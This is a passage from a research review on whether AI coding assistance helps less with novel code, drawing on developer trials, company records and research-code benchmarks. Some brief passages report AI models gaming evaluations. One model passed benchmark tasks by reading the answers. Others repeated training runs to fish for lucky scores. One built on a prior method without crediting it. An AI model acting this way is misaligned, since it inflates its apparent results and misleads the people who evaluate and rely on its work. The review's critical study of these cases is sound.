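Other studies show a similar contrast between small, self-contained tasks and work on established projects. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 14 productivity studies published between 2022 and 2025. They expressed each gain in standard deviations so that time savings and output counts could be compared. The average gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, but the last two were not reliably different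 from zero. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which uses one company's records, found the smallest gains in older repositories.

### The second METR trial and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in the first trial. The time changes below come from METR (2026), and negative figures mean tasks took less time with AI.

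| Group | Change in time with AI (95% interval) | Speed uplift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

The change among returning developers suggests that AI had become considerably more useful to them within a year, although both intervals from the second trial include zero. The new developers seem to have gained less than the returning group, which is a little surprising because their projects included smaller and younger ones, where the explanations for the first trial's result would predict larger gains. The intervals are so wide that this difference may be chance. Both estimates of the gain are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work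 without AI.

A made-up example shows how this lowers the estimate. Two developers each have ten jobs that take two hours each by hand. AI cuts three of the first developer's jobs to half an hour each and makes no difference to the other seven. It cuts all ten of the second developer's jobs to one hour each. Together they would need 40 hours by hand and 25.5 hours with AI, a saving of 36%.

The second developer doesn't want to give up AI for half of the work and declines to take part. That leaves only the first developer, whose time falls from 20 hours to 15.5 with AI, a saving of 22.5%. But the first developer worries about having to do jobs by hand that AI would speed up, and holds back two of the three jobs on which it helps. The remaining eight take 16 hours by hand and 14.5 with AI, so the measured saving is about 9%. Random assignment can't correct this, because both developers make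 their decisions before it happens.

METR saw both kinds of behaviour. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people refuse to take part. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, so the missing tasks were not all small. Microsoft had faced a milder version of the problem in its Copilot trial, which ended early because developers in the comparison group wanted the tool too.

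Other problems arose after jobs were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish jobs they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the average time without AI would be too short, and the study would understate AI's benefit. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran and had trouble saying how long each job took. If they counted the agent's running time as their own, the study would again understate the benefit. METR thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound on the speedup and has been redesigning the study.

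*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis of the public data, found a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The analyst chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference, and gave no margins of error, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The first group also contains only longer tasks, because AI can't save an hour on a task that takes 30 minutes by hand. But the result agrees with the first trial, where developers could also tell which tasks AI would help with most.

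The missing tasks are a more serious problem because developers who can spot which tasks gain most from AI will tend to withhold those. The analyst tried to allow for this by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that they would have gained about as much as the best cases in the data. The largest estimated gain for any developer was 25%. On these assumptions, the overall speed-up rises from 6% to about 20%. This is only a rough illustration because nobody has data on the missing tasks.

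### New to the developer or new to everyone

METR's rating of prior experience was the closest these trials came to measuring novelty. AI did relatively better on tasks that were new to the developer, which runs against the common claim that it helps less with novel work. But a task can be new to the developer and still be common in public code. When a developer writes their first Git hook, for example, the model has probably learned from many others. It has no such advantage over someone inventing a new optimiser, so we can't assume that AI would help in the same way.

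None of these trials sorted tasks by how many precedents they had. In its first trial, METR asked developers to label each task as a bug fix, a new feature, an exploration or a refactor (a reorganisation of existing code), but a new feature can be routine. The two-hour guideline also largely excluded tasks with vague goals and methods that need long training runs to judge. METR has run a separate trial on a research task, but these trials of everyday development cannot show whether uplift falls when tasks have fewer precedents.

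These trials show how easily a study could get the wrong answer. Uplift was 2.3 for freelancers building a web server in 2022 and 0.84 for experts maintaining their own projects in 2025, although the experts had much better tools and both groups did routine work. If a study compared experts writing novel code with newcomers writing routine code, AI would probably seem to help less on novel code even if novelty made no difference. If the novel code were in a new project and the routine code in a ten-year-old one, the bias could go the other way.

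## Company and repository records of AI-assisted programming

Companies and code-hosting sites keep a record of every change to a program, so researchers can follow thousands of programmers' ordinary work over years. No large study of these records labels changes as novel or routine, but some divide them in ways that overlap with novelty. Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?*, comes closest by comparing popular programming languages with rare ones. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in the *Science* version of *Who is using AI to code?*, can identify changes that bring in a new library. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* separates new features from fixes and maintenance. Demirer and colleagues do not divide their data by kind of task.

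### The Stanford study

Yegor Denisov-Blanch's research group at Stanford has collected records of code changes by more than 100,000 engineers at over 600 companies. Most of the code is private. The companies are not a random sample, because they volunteer and, according to Stanford's *Software Engineering Productivity Research* page, get an analysis of their own engineers in return.

The group wanted a better measure of output than lines of code or pull requests. Ideally, 10 to 15 experts would independently rate each change for quality, complexity and how long it would take to write. That is too slow and expensive for tens of millions of changes, so the group built a model to predict the panel's ratings from the code. The group measures a team's output as the amount of functionality it delivers over time. The model also identifies rework (changes to recently finished code), which Denisov-Blanch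 regards as waste.

Much of the extra code that teams produced with AI was rework. In a 2025 talk, *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?*, Denisov-Blanch estimated that AI led teams to deliver 30% to 40% more code, but that repairs to this code reduced the net gain to between 15% and 20%. At one company, pull requests rose by 14% after it adopted AI, but output as measured by Denisov-Blanch's group rose by 1%, and rework grew to 2.6 times its earlier level.

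The net gains differed a good deal between kinds of work:

| | Gain on simple tasks | Gain on complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New projects | 30% to 40% | 10% to 15% |
| Existing projects | 15% to 20% | 0% to 10% |
| Popular languages, such as Python and Java | 20% to 25% | 10% to 15% |
| Rare languages, such as COBOL, Haskell and Elixir | 0% to 5% | −5% to 5% |

The figures for new and existing projects come from 136 teams at 27 companies, and Denisov-Blanch offers all the ranges only as rough guidelines. The figures date from early 2025, before most programmers used coding agents, so they are too old to show how much AI helps now. The differences between the rows are still informative.

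### Rare languages and complex tasks as substitutes for novelty

Code in a rare language is a reasonable proxy for code with few precedents, because a model has learned from fewer similar examples even though the task may be no different. A payroll program follows the same tax rules in COBOL as in Java, and a COBOL programmer may find it no harder to write, but a model has far more public Java to learn from.

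In the Stanford data, using a rare language reduces the gain from AI more than working on a complex task does. At the midpoint of each range, AI raises output by 22.5% on simple tasks in popular languages, 12.5% on complex tasks in popular languages, and 2.5% on simple tasks in rare languages. Of the large records, this one gives the most support to the claim that AI helps less on novel code.

The gap may have other causes. Many COBOL programs are decades old and full of unwritten conventions. Programmers in rare languages may also use AI less, as Denisov-Blanch says that people stop using a tool that helps only two times in five. The gap has probably narrowed since early 2025, given how well the strongest agents of 2026 handled Brainfuck. As in the Brainfuck tests, the language is rare but the work is mostly routine.

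Complexity is a poorer stand-in for novelty. Some complex tasks have many precedents, such as moving a shop's database to a new system while the shop stays open, and some novel tasks are short and simple, such as writing the rule for a new optimiser, which may take only twenty lines. Complex tasks also tend to involve more files and vaguer goals, either of which could reduce the gain from AI assistance. Complexity and novelty overlap somewhat, since Denisov-Blanch describes the simple tasks in new projects as often repetitive and well defined. But the data can't show how much of the difference in gains between simple and complex tasks comes from that overlap.

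A new project doesn't necessarily contain novel code. Someone who builds an online shop from scratch will write almost nothing that others haven't written before. The larger gains in new projects fit the theory that unwritten conventions are the main obstacle to AI assistance. But conventions can't explain everything, because AI seems to have helped slightly less with complex tasks in new projects than with simple tasks in old ones.

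### Objections to the scoring

Much of the criticism of the scoring began in late 2024, when Denisov-Blanch used it to claim that about 9.5% of software engineers do virtually nothing. 404 Media's *Are Overemployed ‘Ghost Engineers’ Making Six Figures to Do Nothing?* describes how the claim spread through Silicon Valley.

BlueOptima's *Review of “Predicting Expert Evaluations of Software Code Reviews”* objects that the experts rated only 70 of the 1.73 million changes in the group's data. Jellyfish notes that the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts' ranged from 0.86 for the time a change would take to write down to 0.30 for how easy the code would be to maintain (1 would be perfect agreement). Both companies sell their own tools for measuring programmers, so they have an interest in the dispute, but their points about the published work are fair. A programmer at yieldcode.blog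 adds that only three of the ten experts were working engineers, and argues that the model would give a low score to a one-line check that prevents expensive crashes.

Denisov-Blanch says that the model has since improved and now correlates above 0.85 with the experts. Even the older version did well on writing time, which matters most for estimates of output. The weak result for maintainability is a bigger problem for claims about quality, such as the 9% fall in code quality at the company where pull requests rose by 14%.

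Two problems matter more for novel code. The first published test of the model used Java, so the model may be less accurate on Haskell or COBOL, and the comparison between languages is valid only if it is equally accurate on all of them. The score also reflects how long an expert would take to write the finished code. If a researcher spends a month finding a three-line improvement to a training method, the score includes only the time needed to write those three lines.

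### New libraries in open-source Python

Daniotti and colleagues counted commits, a simpler measure of output, but had to work out which code AI had written. They collected more than 30 million commits that 160,097 developers in six countries made to open-source Python projects between 2019 and 2024.

The researchers trained a detector on functions (self-contained blocks of code) written by people and by AI. The human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable models existed. To produce the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The two functions in each pair did much the same job, so the detector had to learn how AI writes code rather than what the code does. Given one human-written and one AI-written function, it rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. It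 is somewhat less accurate on code from newer models.

By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 23% to 24% in Germany and France, 20% in India, and smaller shares in China and Russia. Daniotti and colleagues compared each American developer's output at different levels of AI use. They estimate that going from no AI use to 29% raises commits by 3.6%. Their 2025 draft put the increase at 2.4%. Errors in detecting AI-written code probably make the 3.6% estimate too low.

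Only experienced developers clearly gained, making about 6.2% more commits at the same level of AI use. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for more of their code (37%, against 27% for the most experienced) but showed no clear benefit. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced people are quicker to spot AI's mistakes. By contrast, the Copilot trial at Microsoft found larger gains for newer employees, though that difference may have been due to chance.

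Daniotti and colleagues also found that at 29% AI use, developers introduced about 2.7% more new combinations of libraries, which earlier research had treated as a sign of innovation. The result changed little when limited to the 5,000 most common libraries, so it doesn't come from developers adding obscure packages. Commits that added new libraries rose by 3.6%, the same as commits in general. If AI only helped people repeat familiar work, commits with new libraries should have risen less.

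That is evidence against the broadest version of the claim, but it is weak because a combination new to one developer may be common in public code, like the unfamiliar tasks in METR's first trial. The data also end before coding agents became common.

### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, draws on the company's records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and the company reached its target in the tenth month.

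AI probably accounts for only part of this increase. The study's main estimate is a 46% gain, based on comparing each developer before and after they began using AI and adjusting for changes that affected the whole company in the same month. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which suggests that the extra code was not obviously worse, although this measure would not detect code that becomes hard to maintain years later.

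Hao He and colleagues used titles and branch names to sort pull requests by type of work. They estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers produced 2.1 times as many new features, 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.9 times as much maintenance (such as tests, documentation and library updates) as they would have without AI. Maintenance grew the least, but it should have grown the most if AI helped mainly with the most routine work.

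A third of the pull requests had titles that fitted no category. AI writes more regular titles than people do, so some of the apparent growth may be work that would previously have gone unclassified. Some of the fixes may repair bugs that AI introduced. New features are often routine, so even perfect labels would not separate novel code from routine code.

*The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) reports a different pattern in older data. It compares Python packages with R packages to study the early autocomplete version of Copilot. In one check, the average Python package gained 5.7 contributions that added no new functions and only 0.7 that did. These are counts, so the percentage gains may have been closer together if contributions without new functions were already more common. It is also plausible that autocomplete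 helped mostly with small edits and that agents can now build whole features.

Repository age made a clearer difference at the company that set the target. AI use raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. This agrees with the Stanford result for new and existing projects. The company's oldest code dates from 2012, and its newer repositories use more modern technology, so age may not be the only cause.

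Other records come no closer to measuring novelty. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and tested whether they switched to easier types of task in weeks when they used Copilot heavily. This test is a sensible check on the average gain, but it doesn't estimate the gain for each type of task separately.

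*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) sorted files by purpose and found signs of AI in 39% of documentation files, 34% of files with a program's core logic and 22% of test files. Tests are usually among the most routine code in a project, so programmers evidently did not use AI only for routine work. The paper suggests that they were more careful with tests because so much depends on them. These percentages don't measure how much time AI saved.

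### From written code to released software

Demirer and colleagues measured AI's effect from writing code to releasing software. Using all three generations of tools (autocomplete, supervised agents, and agents that work alone) raised commits by 180%, the number of projects a developer contributed to by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

They explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human work, such as reviewing and testing. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, and people put the same effort into the next stage as before. The output of that next stage then grows by a factor of

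(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 reflects how strongly each stage depends on the one before. The exponent of −3 reflects how poorly extra code makes up for a shortage of human work, and comes from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If the amount of code doubles, the next stage grows by 43%. If it grows tenfold, the next stage grows by 59%. Even unlimited code would add almost nothing more, because people can't review or test any more of it.

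Applying the formula repeatedly to autocomplete, starting from the measured increase in lines of code, gives the middle column below.

| Increase in | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, from the formula | Supervised agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% |
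| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues chose the formula's two constants to fit the autocomplete figures, so the close match there is not independent evidence. The results for agents are a better test. For a 741% increase in lines, the formula predicts a 58% increase in files changed, but the number of files changed actually rose by 187%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help with the later stages, which autocomplete can't do. If so, the gap between code written and software released should shrink as agents take over more of those stages.

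Even the rise in releases may overstate the gain to users. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps did not rise, judging by the number of ratings they received in their first three months. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time for more apps.

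### What review adds to the cost

At the company that doubled its output, human review didn't keep up. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered much of the difference. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to approval than others of similar size by the same author.

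Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when it came to about $19 per pull request. That is cheap compared with an engineer's time, but more than ten times the cost per pull request in July 2025.

AI research projects may be under less strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source AI repositories and found signs of AI use in at least 17% of recent pull requests. People were typically about eight percentage points less likely to review these than other pull requests, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. These repositories are closer to research than most in this section, though the study doesn't separate work on new methods from routine maintenance.

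Review time could make AI look worse at writing novel code than routine code even if it wrote both equally well. Suppose two jobs each take eight hours by hand. The routine job needs seven hours of writing and one of review. The novel job needs four hours of each, because the reviewer has no familiar pattern to compare the code with and has to work through the reasoning. If AI makes the writing four times as fast in both cases and leaves review time unchanged, the routine job takes 2.75 hours, a 2.9-fold speedup, and the novel job takes five hours, a 1.6-fold speedup. Researchers who recorded only total time would find that AI helps less with novel code, and might wrongly attribute the difference to a lack of precedents for the AI to draw on.

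Release figures are less relevant to research, since a researcher may run a training script a few times and never publish it. The slow human stages of such work are more likely to be designing the experiment and interpreting the result. Counts of code, including the amounts of AI-written code that Anthropic and Google DeepMind report, still measure the start of the process, where AI's effect is largest.

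## Benchmarks that ask models to implement methods from new papers

Company records can't show whether anyone had written a piece of code before, but benchmark designers can control this by choosing the tasks. In 2025, two groups of researchers built tests from methods in papers so recent that many models could not have learned from the code.

### From a passage in a paper to a test

Benchmark designers start with a paper whose code is public and delete the lines that carry out the paper's main contribution. A model gets the paper and the remaining code, and has to write the missing lines. A program then runs the new code on prepared inputs and compares its output with that of the original.

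Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built *SciReplicate-Bench*, a set of 100 tasks that ask models to implement methods from 36 language-processing papers published in 2024. They moved each core algorithm into its own function and removed all randomness so that correct code would give the same output every time. This took about 12 hours per paper. Each task has ten test cases, and a model passes only if its code matches the original code's output on all ten.

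In a made-up task of this kind, a paper proposes that a language model should learn less from words it already predicts well. In training, the penalty for a word is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. The method, described in the paper's key passage, is to multiply each word's penalty by 1 − *p* and take the average. The benchmark's designers delete the lines of code that do this and leave the function's name, its input (a list of probabilities) and its output (a single number).

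One test case has two words, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. Their penalties are 0.693 and 1.386, and their weights are 0.5 and 0.75. A model that follows the passage exactly gets (0.5 × 0.693 + 0.75 × 1.386) / 2 = 0.693.

But the original code also rescales the weights to average 1, a step the researchers forgot to mention in the paper. The weights become 0.8 and 1.2, and the expected answer is 1.109. The model fails, although its code runs and correctly implements the method as described. If another test case contains only words with a probability of 1, every weight is zero, and the rescaling divides by zero unless the code handles that case.

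*ResearchCodeBench* (Hua, Hua and colleagues, 2025) has 212 tasks based on 20 machine-learning papers from 2024 and 2025. The model gets the paper and the incomplete code in a single prompt. Each task is weighted by the number of lines of code in its answer, so a model that solves four five-line tasks and fails one 20-line task scores 50%, not 80%.

### The first scores

The best model on SciReplicate-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 39 of the 100 tasks. None of the more than 30 models tested on ResearchCodeBench reached 40%, and the best score on a harder subset of its tasks was 33%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now, and their errors are more informative.

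Xiang and colleagues varied what each model could look at. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| What the model had besides a description of the algorithm | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the function's inputs and outputs | 7 |
| The rest of the paper and the work it cites | 5 |
| The project's other code, the web and a compiler | 32 |
| All of the above | 39 |

Access to the project's code made by far the largest difference. Without it, a model had to guess function names, and about 80% of the code from the seven models tested failed with what Xiang and colleagues class as syntax errors. With full access, the share fell to 25%, and most of the remaining errors came from misusing the project's functions. So the main obstacle in the first two rows was an unfamiliar codebase, which would also stop a model from fixing a routine bug.

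The models seemed to understand the algorithms well. Xiang and colleagues had them mark each step of their reasoning with a comment, and compared these steps with those in the original code. The average match was 0.73 out of 1 even without any extra material. This score probably overstates their understanding, because a model can copy a step from the description into a comment and still code it wrongly.

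The prompts in ResearchCodeBench included the surrounding code. Hua and colleagues found that models handled basic Python syntax correctly and struggled mainly to make the code match the intended algorithm.

Some of the failures on SciReplicate-Bench occurred because the papers left out details or described them differently from their code. The missing details included guards against dividing by zero, rules for when to stop training, and settings such as the batch size. When Xiang and colleagues gave three models a list of all the missing or mismatched details, DeepSeek-V3 solved 47 tasks instead of 22. GPT-4o-mini rose only from 17 to 22, and o3-mini from 18 to 22, gains small enough to be due to chance.

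Researchers coding their own new method can give an assistant details that these models lacked, because they know most of them or can decide them on the spot. DeepSeek-V3's improvement suggests that, for a sufficiently capable model, much of the apparent difficulty with novel code comes from incomplete descriptions.

### Papers from after a model's training cutoff

Thirteen of the 20 papers in ResearchCodeBench have code repositories that began after January 2025, the latest date covered by any tested model's training data. Every model scored lower on those 13 papers than on the full set. This is the most direct evidence from these benchmarks that AI is worse at novel code.

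The drop also understates the difference between old and new papers, because the full set includes the 13 new ones. If all the papers count equally, and a model scores 45% on the seven older papers and 30% on the 13 newer ones, its score on the full set is (7 × 45 + 13 × 30) / 20, or about 35%. The drop from the full set to the newer papers is then only about five points, although the gap between older and newer papers is 15.

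The cause of the drop is less clear. The models may have seen the older code in training, or the newer papers may be harder. Testing a model with a training cutoff before December 2023 could help separate these explanations, because none of the 20 repositories is older than that. If that model also scored lower on the 13 newer papers, training on the older code could not explain the difference.

In *ResearchCodeBench*, Hua and colleagues also ran each model with and without the paper in its prompt. Some of the strongest models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, scored up to 30 percentage points higher with the paper, while small models gained nothing or did worse. Since no model scored above 40% overall, a model that gained 30 points needed the paper for most of its successes. Strong models could therefore write code for methods that they could not have reproduced from memory.

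A later comparison by date, *Reconstruction* (2026), tests whether a model can work out a paper's idea, rather than its code, from the earlier work the paper cites. Across six fields, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 15.4 on papers from before its cutoff and 12.0 on later ones. In machine learning, the two scores were nearly the same, at 8.3 and 8.1.

Tests that rely on papers being newer than a model's training data also go out of date quickly. *Reconstruction* puts Opus 4.8's cutoff at the end of January 2026, so the papers in both 2025 benchmarks are now old enough to be in its training data. A very high score from a current model would be much weaker evidence about novel code than the same score in 2025. The better evidence on 2026 models comes from newer and longer tests.

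### Reproducing a whole paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, by writing all the code from scratch and running the experiments. With help from the researchers who wrote the papers, Starace and colleagues divided the work into 8,316 items that could be marked separately, about 400 per paper. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. Machine-learning PhDs who tried some of the same papers did better than the models.

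*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) has 93 tasks from several scientific disciplines and is separate from PaperBench, despite the similar name. It was among the first tests to include models from autumn 2026. "Validation" in the table covers reproducing the paper's key results and checking them.

| Model | Fully reproduced | Partial credit | Modelling | Running experiments | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
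| GPT-6 Astra | 14% | 59% | 73% | 69% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13% | 58% | 71% | 70% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 53% | 67% | 67% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 8% | 49% | 62% | 61% | 42% |

Full reproduction rates are low partly because the tasks are long. GPT-6 Astra took an average of six hours per task. If a task had ten independent steps and an agent got each one right 82% of the time, it would complete all ten only 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰ = 0.14). The same compounding would lower success rates on long routine tasks.

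Agents lose the most credit when they have to get the right numbers, and *PRBench* (2026) found this in physics as well. The best agent, which used GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall in March 2026. It understood the methods well, but no agent reproduced any paper from start to finish. When a final number is wrong, an agent can't tell from it which of many small choices caused the error, so these mistakes are slow to find.

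Agents do much better when the original code is available. CORE-Bench tests whether they can get a paper's published code to run and reproduce the paper's results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark's hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025, and that the benchmark's maintainers declared it solved. The same paper reports that the top result on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, rose from 17% to 64% between October 2024 and February 2026.

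*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* warns against judging current models by older models' test results. On one test of scientific work, recent models' scores ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% for GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 22% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53%.

### Ordinary repository work over the same period

SWE-bench, the best-known test of routine programming, has 2,294 real examples from 12 open-source projects (Willison 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Of these, 850 come from Django, a framework for building websites. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 of the examples. In each task, an agent gets a bug report or request and has to change the code so that it passes automatic tests (Stanford AIMS Lab, *SWE-bench Verified*).

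Scores on this kind of test tend to make agents look better at routine work than they are, partly because of contamination, since the fixes are public. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports that the company Datacurve audited some older benchmarks and found that Claude had passed some tasks by reading the answer. Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark, so it had a reason to look for such faults.

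Code can also pass the tests without being good enough to merge. Maintainers who reviewed AI-written changes for METR found this was true of about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. If an agent passes 80 tasks out of 100, a project might accept only 40 of its changes. METR adds in its *Notes* that agents might do better with human feedback, which the benchmark doesn't give them. Fewer passing solutions may be rejected when the code is for research, since a script that produces one figure for one paper has no maintainers to satisfy, but many would be rejected for something like nanochat.

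Faults in research benchmarks can instead lower scores, as when a paper omits a detail that the test requires. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of an older test of scientific coding, concluded that defects in the original had made models look worse than they were. Comparing raw scores on routine and research benchmarks is therefore likely to exaggerate how much worse AI is at research code.

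Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, avoids some of these problems. It has 113 tasks in 91 active open-source repositories and five programming languages, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there is no public fix to learn from. Agents work without internet access, and the tests check what the program does, not whether it matches a particular solution. DeepSWE therefore shows how agents handle ordinary software tasks when they can't have seen the answers.

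GPT-5.4 scored 56% on DeepSWE at its launch in May 2026. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists the best score by October as 79%, from Meta's Muse Wonder Full. Datacurve revised the grading between those dates, which may explain part of the rise.

These agents do better on DeepSWE than on *PAPERBENCHX*, but this doesn't isolate novelty, because DeepSWE involves changing a working project and *PAPERBENCHX* involves a whole scientific study. It would be fairer to compare tasks that take a person equally long. FrontierSWE comes a little closer to a fair comparison. According to Epoch AI's page *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the current version has 34 tasks on which each agent may spend up to 20 hours. The agents all run in the same simple program, and there are separate scores for implementation, performance and research. One task is to rewrite git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, in the language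 Zig. Another is to train a weather-forecasting model. However, the implementation and research categories aren't purely routine or purely novel, since rewriting git in Zig means using a less common language, and people have trained many weather models.

Scores on research tasks have risen fast, but it is hard to tell whether the gap with routine work has narrowed. Even with perfect data, the answer would depend on the measure. Suppose agents' success rate rises from 60% to 80% on routine tasks and from 40% to 60% on research tasks of the same length. The gap in success rate stays at 20 points. But if a person must do by hand whatever the agent fails to do, and nothing else takes any time, speed uplift is 1 divided by the failure rate. Uplift then rises from 2.5 to 5 on routine tasks but only from 1.7 to 2.5 on research tasks, so the gap in uplift grows.

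### Translating a method and inventing one

A model that restores deleted lines is translating a description into code. Other people have already chosen the problem, come up with the method, discarded the versions that failed and shown that the final one works. In ResearchCodeBench, the gap in the file also shows the model where the new code belongs. A model could therefore do very well at this task without being able to come up with good ideas of its own.

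*ResearchGym* (2026) gives the agent a paper's data, scoring programs and the earlier methods that the paper set out to beat, but no description of the paper's own method, so the agent has to come up with one itself. An agent based on GPT-5 beat the earlier methods in only one of 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the human researchers' solution. Open-ended optimisation tests such as RE-Bench lie somewhere in between, since the agent has a score to improve and some working code to start from.

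Epoch AI tried both conditions on a single method, which makes the comparison more useful. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way to train a language model in the later stages of its development. They judged the results against SDPO, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

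On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but its method was slow, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Most of the method also seems to have come from earlier work. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, which Fable 5 described doing "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A researcher using these agents would have to check every claimed gain, which would take up some of the time saved.

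By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of all by building on a partial version of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but none of these attempts matched the original result.

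Knowing the idea helped but wasn't enough, and Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is having them. But this result comes from only one method, SDPO, which is demanding to implement. Restoring a function takes a few lines and a quick test, whereas SDPO has to work over long, noisy training runs, where a small mistake is hard to tell from a bad idea. Fable 5.1 may have abandoned a sound method for that reason.

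Engineering caused less trouble in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. In these two cases at least, writing unfamiliar code was not what held them back.

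METR's latest results suggest that slow or unreliable checking may matter more than novelty. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, judged by how long they take people. This had been doubling every four months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve quickly where a program can check the answer but were weaker on tasks that call for judgement.

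In one judgement task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A lack of precedents can hardly explain the second result, because models were trained on an enormous amount of philosophy. That result fits better with Karpathy's later view that AI does best where it can practise against an automatic score. The first result is harder to interpret, because designing a test requires an original idea and there is no quick way to check the work.

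## The NanoGPT speedrun: can agents find improvements that people have not?

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model faster. An agent working on it has to improve code that skilled people have already spent two years improving, without knowing what is left to find. An agent that reproduces a paper, by contrast, already knows that a better method exists.

Entrants train a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a fixed collection of web text, using eight H100 GPUs. The clock stops when the model's validation loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not trained on, falls to 3.28. Entrants may change nearly everything else, from the model's design to the low-level code that runs on the GPUs.

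The first run, in May 2024, took about 45 minutes. By March 2026 contestants had set 77 records and cut the time to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes a record of 6.7 seconds from October 2026.

### Where the gains came from

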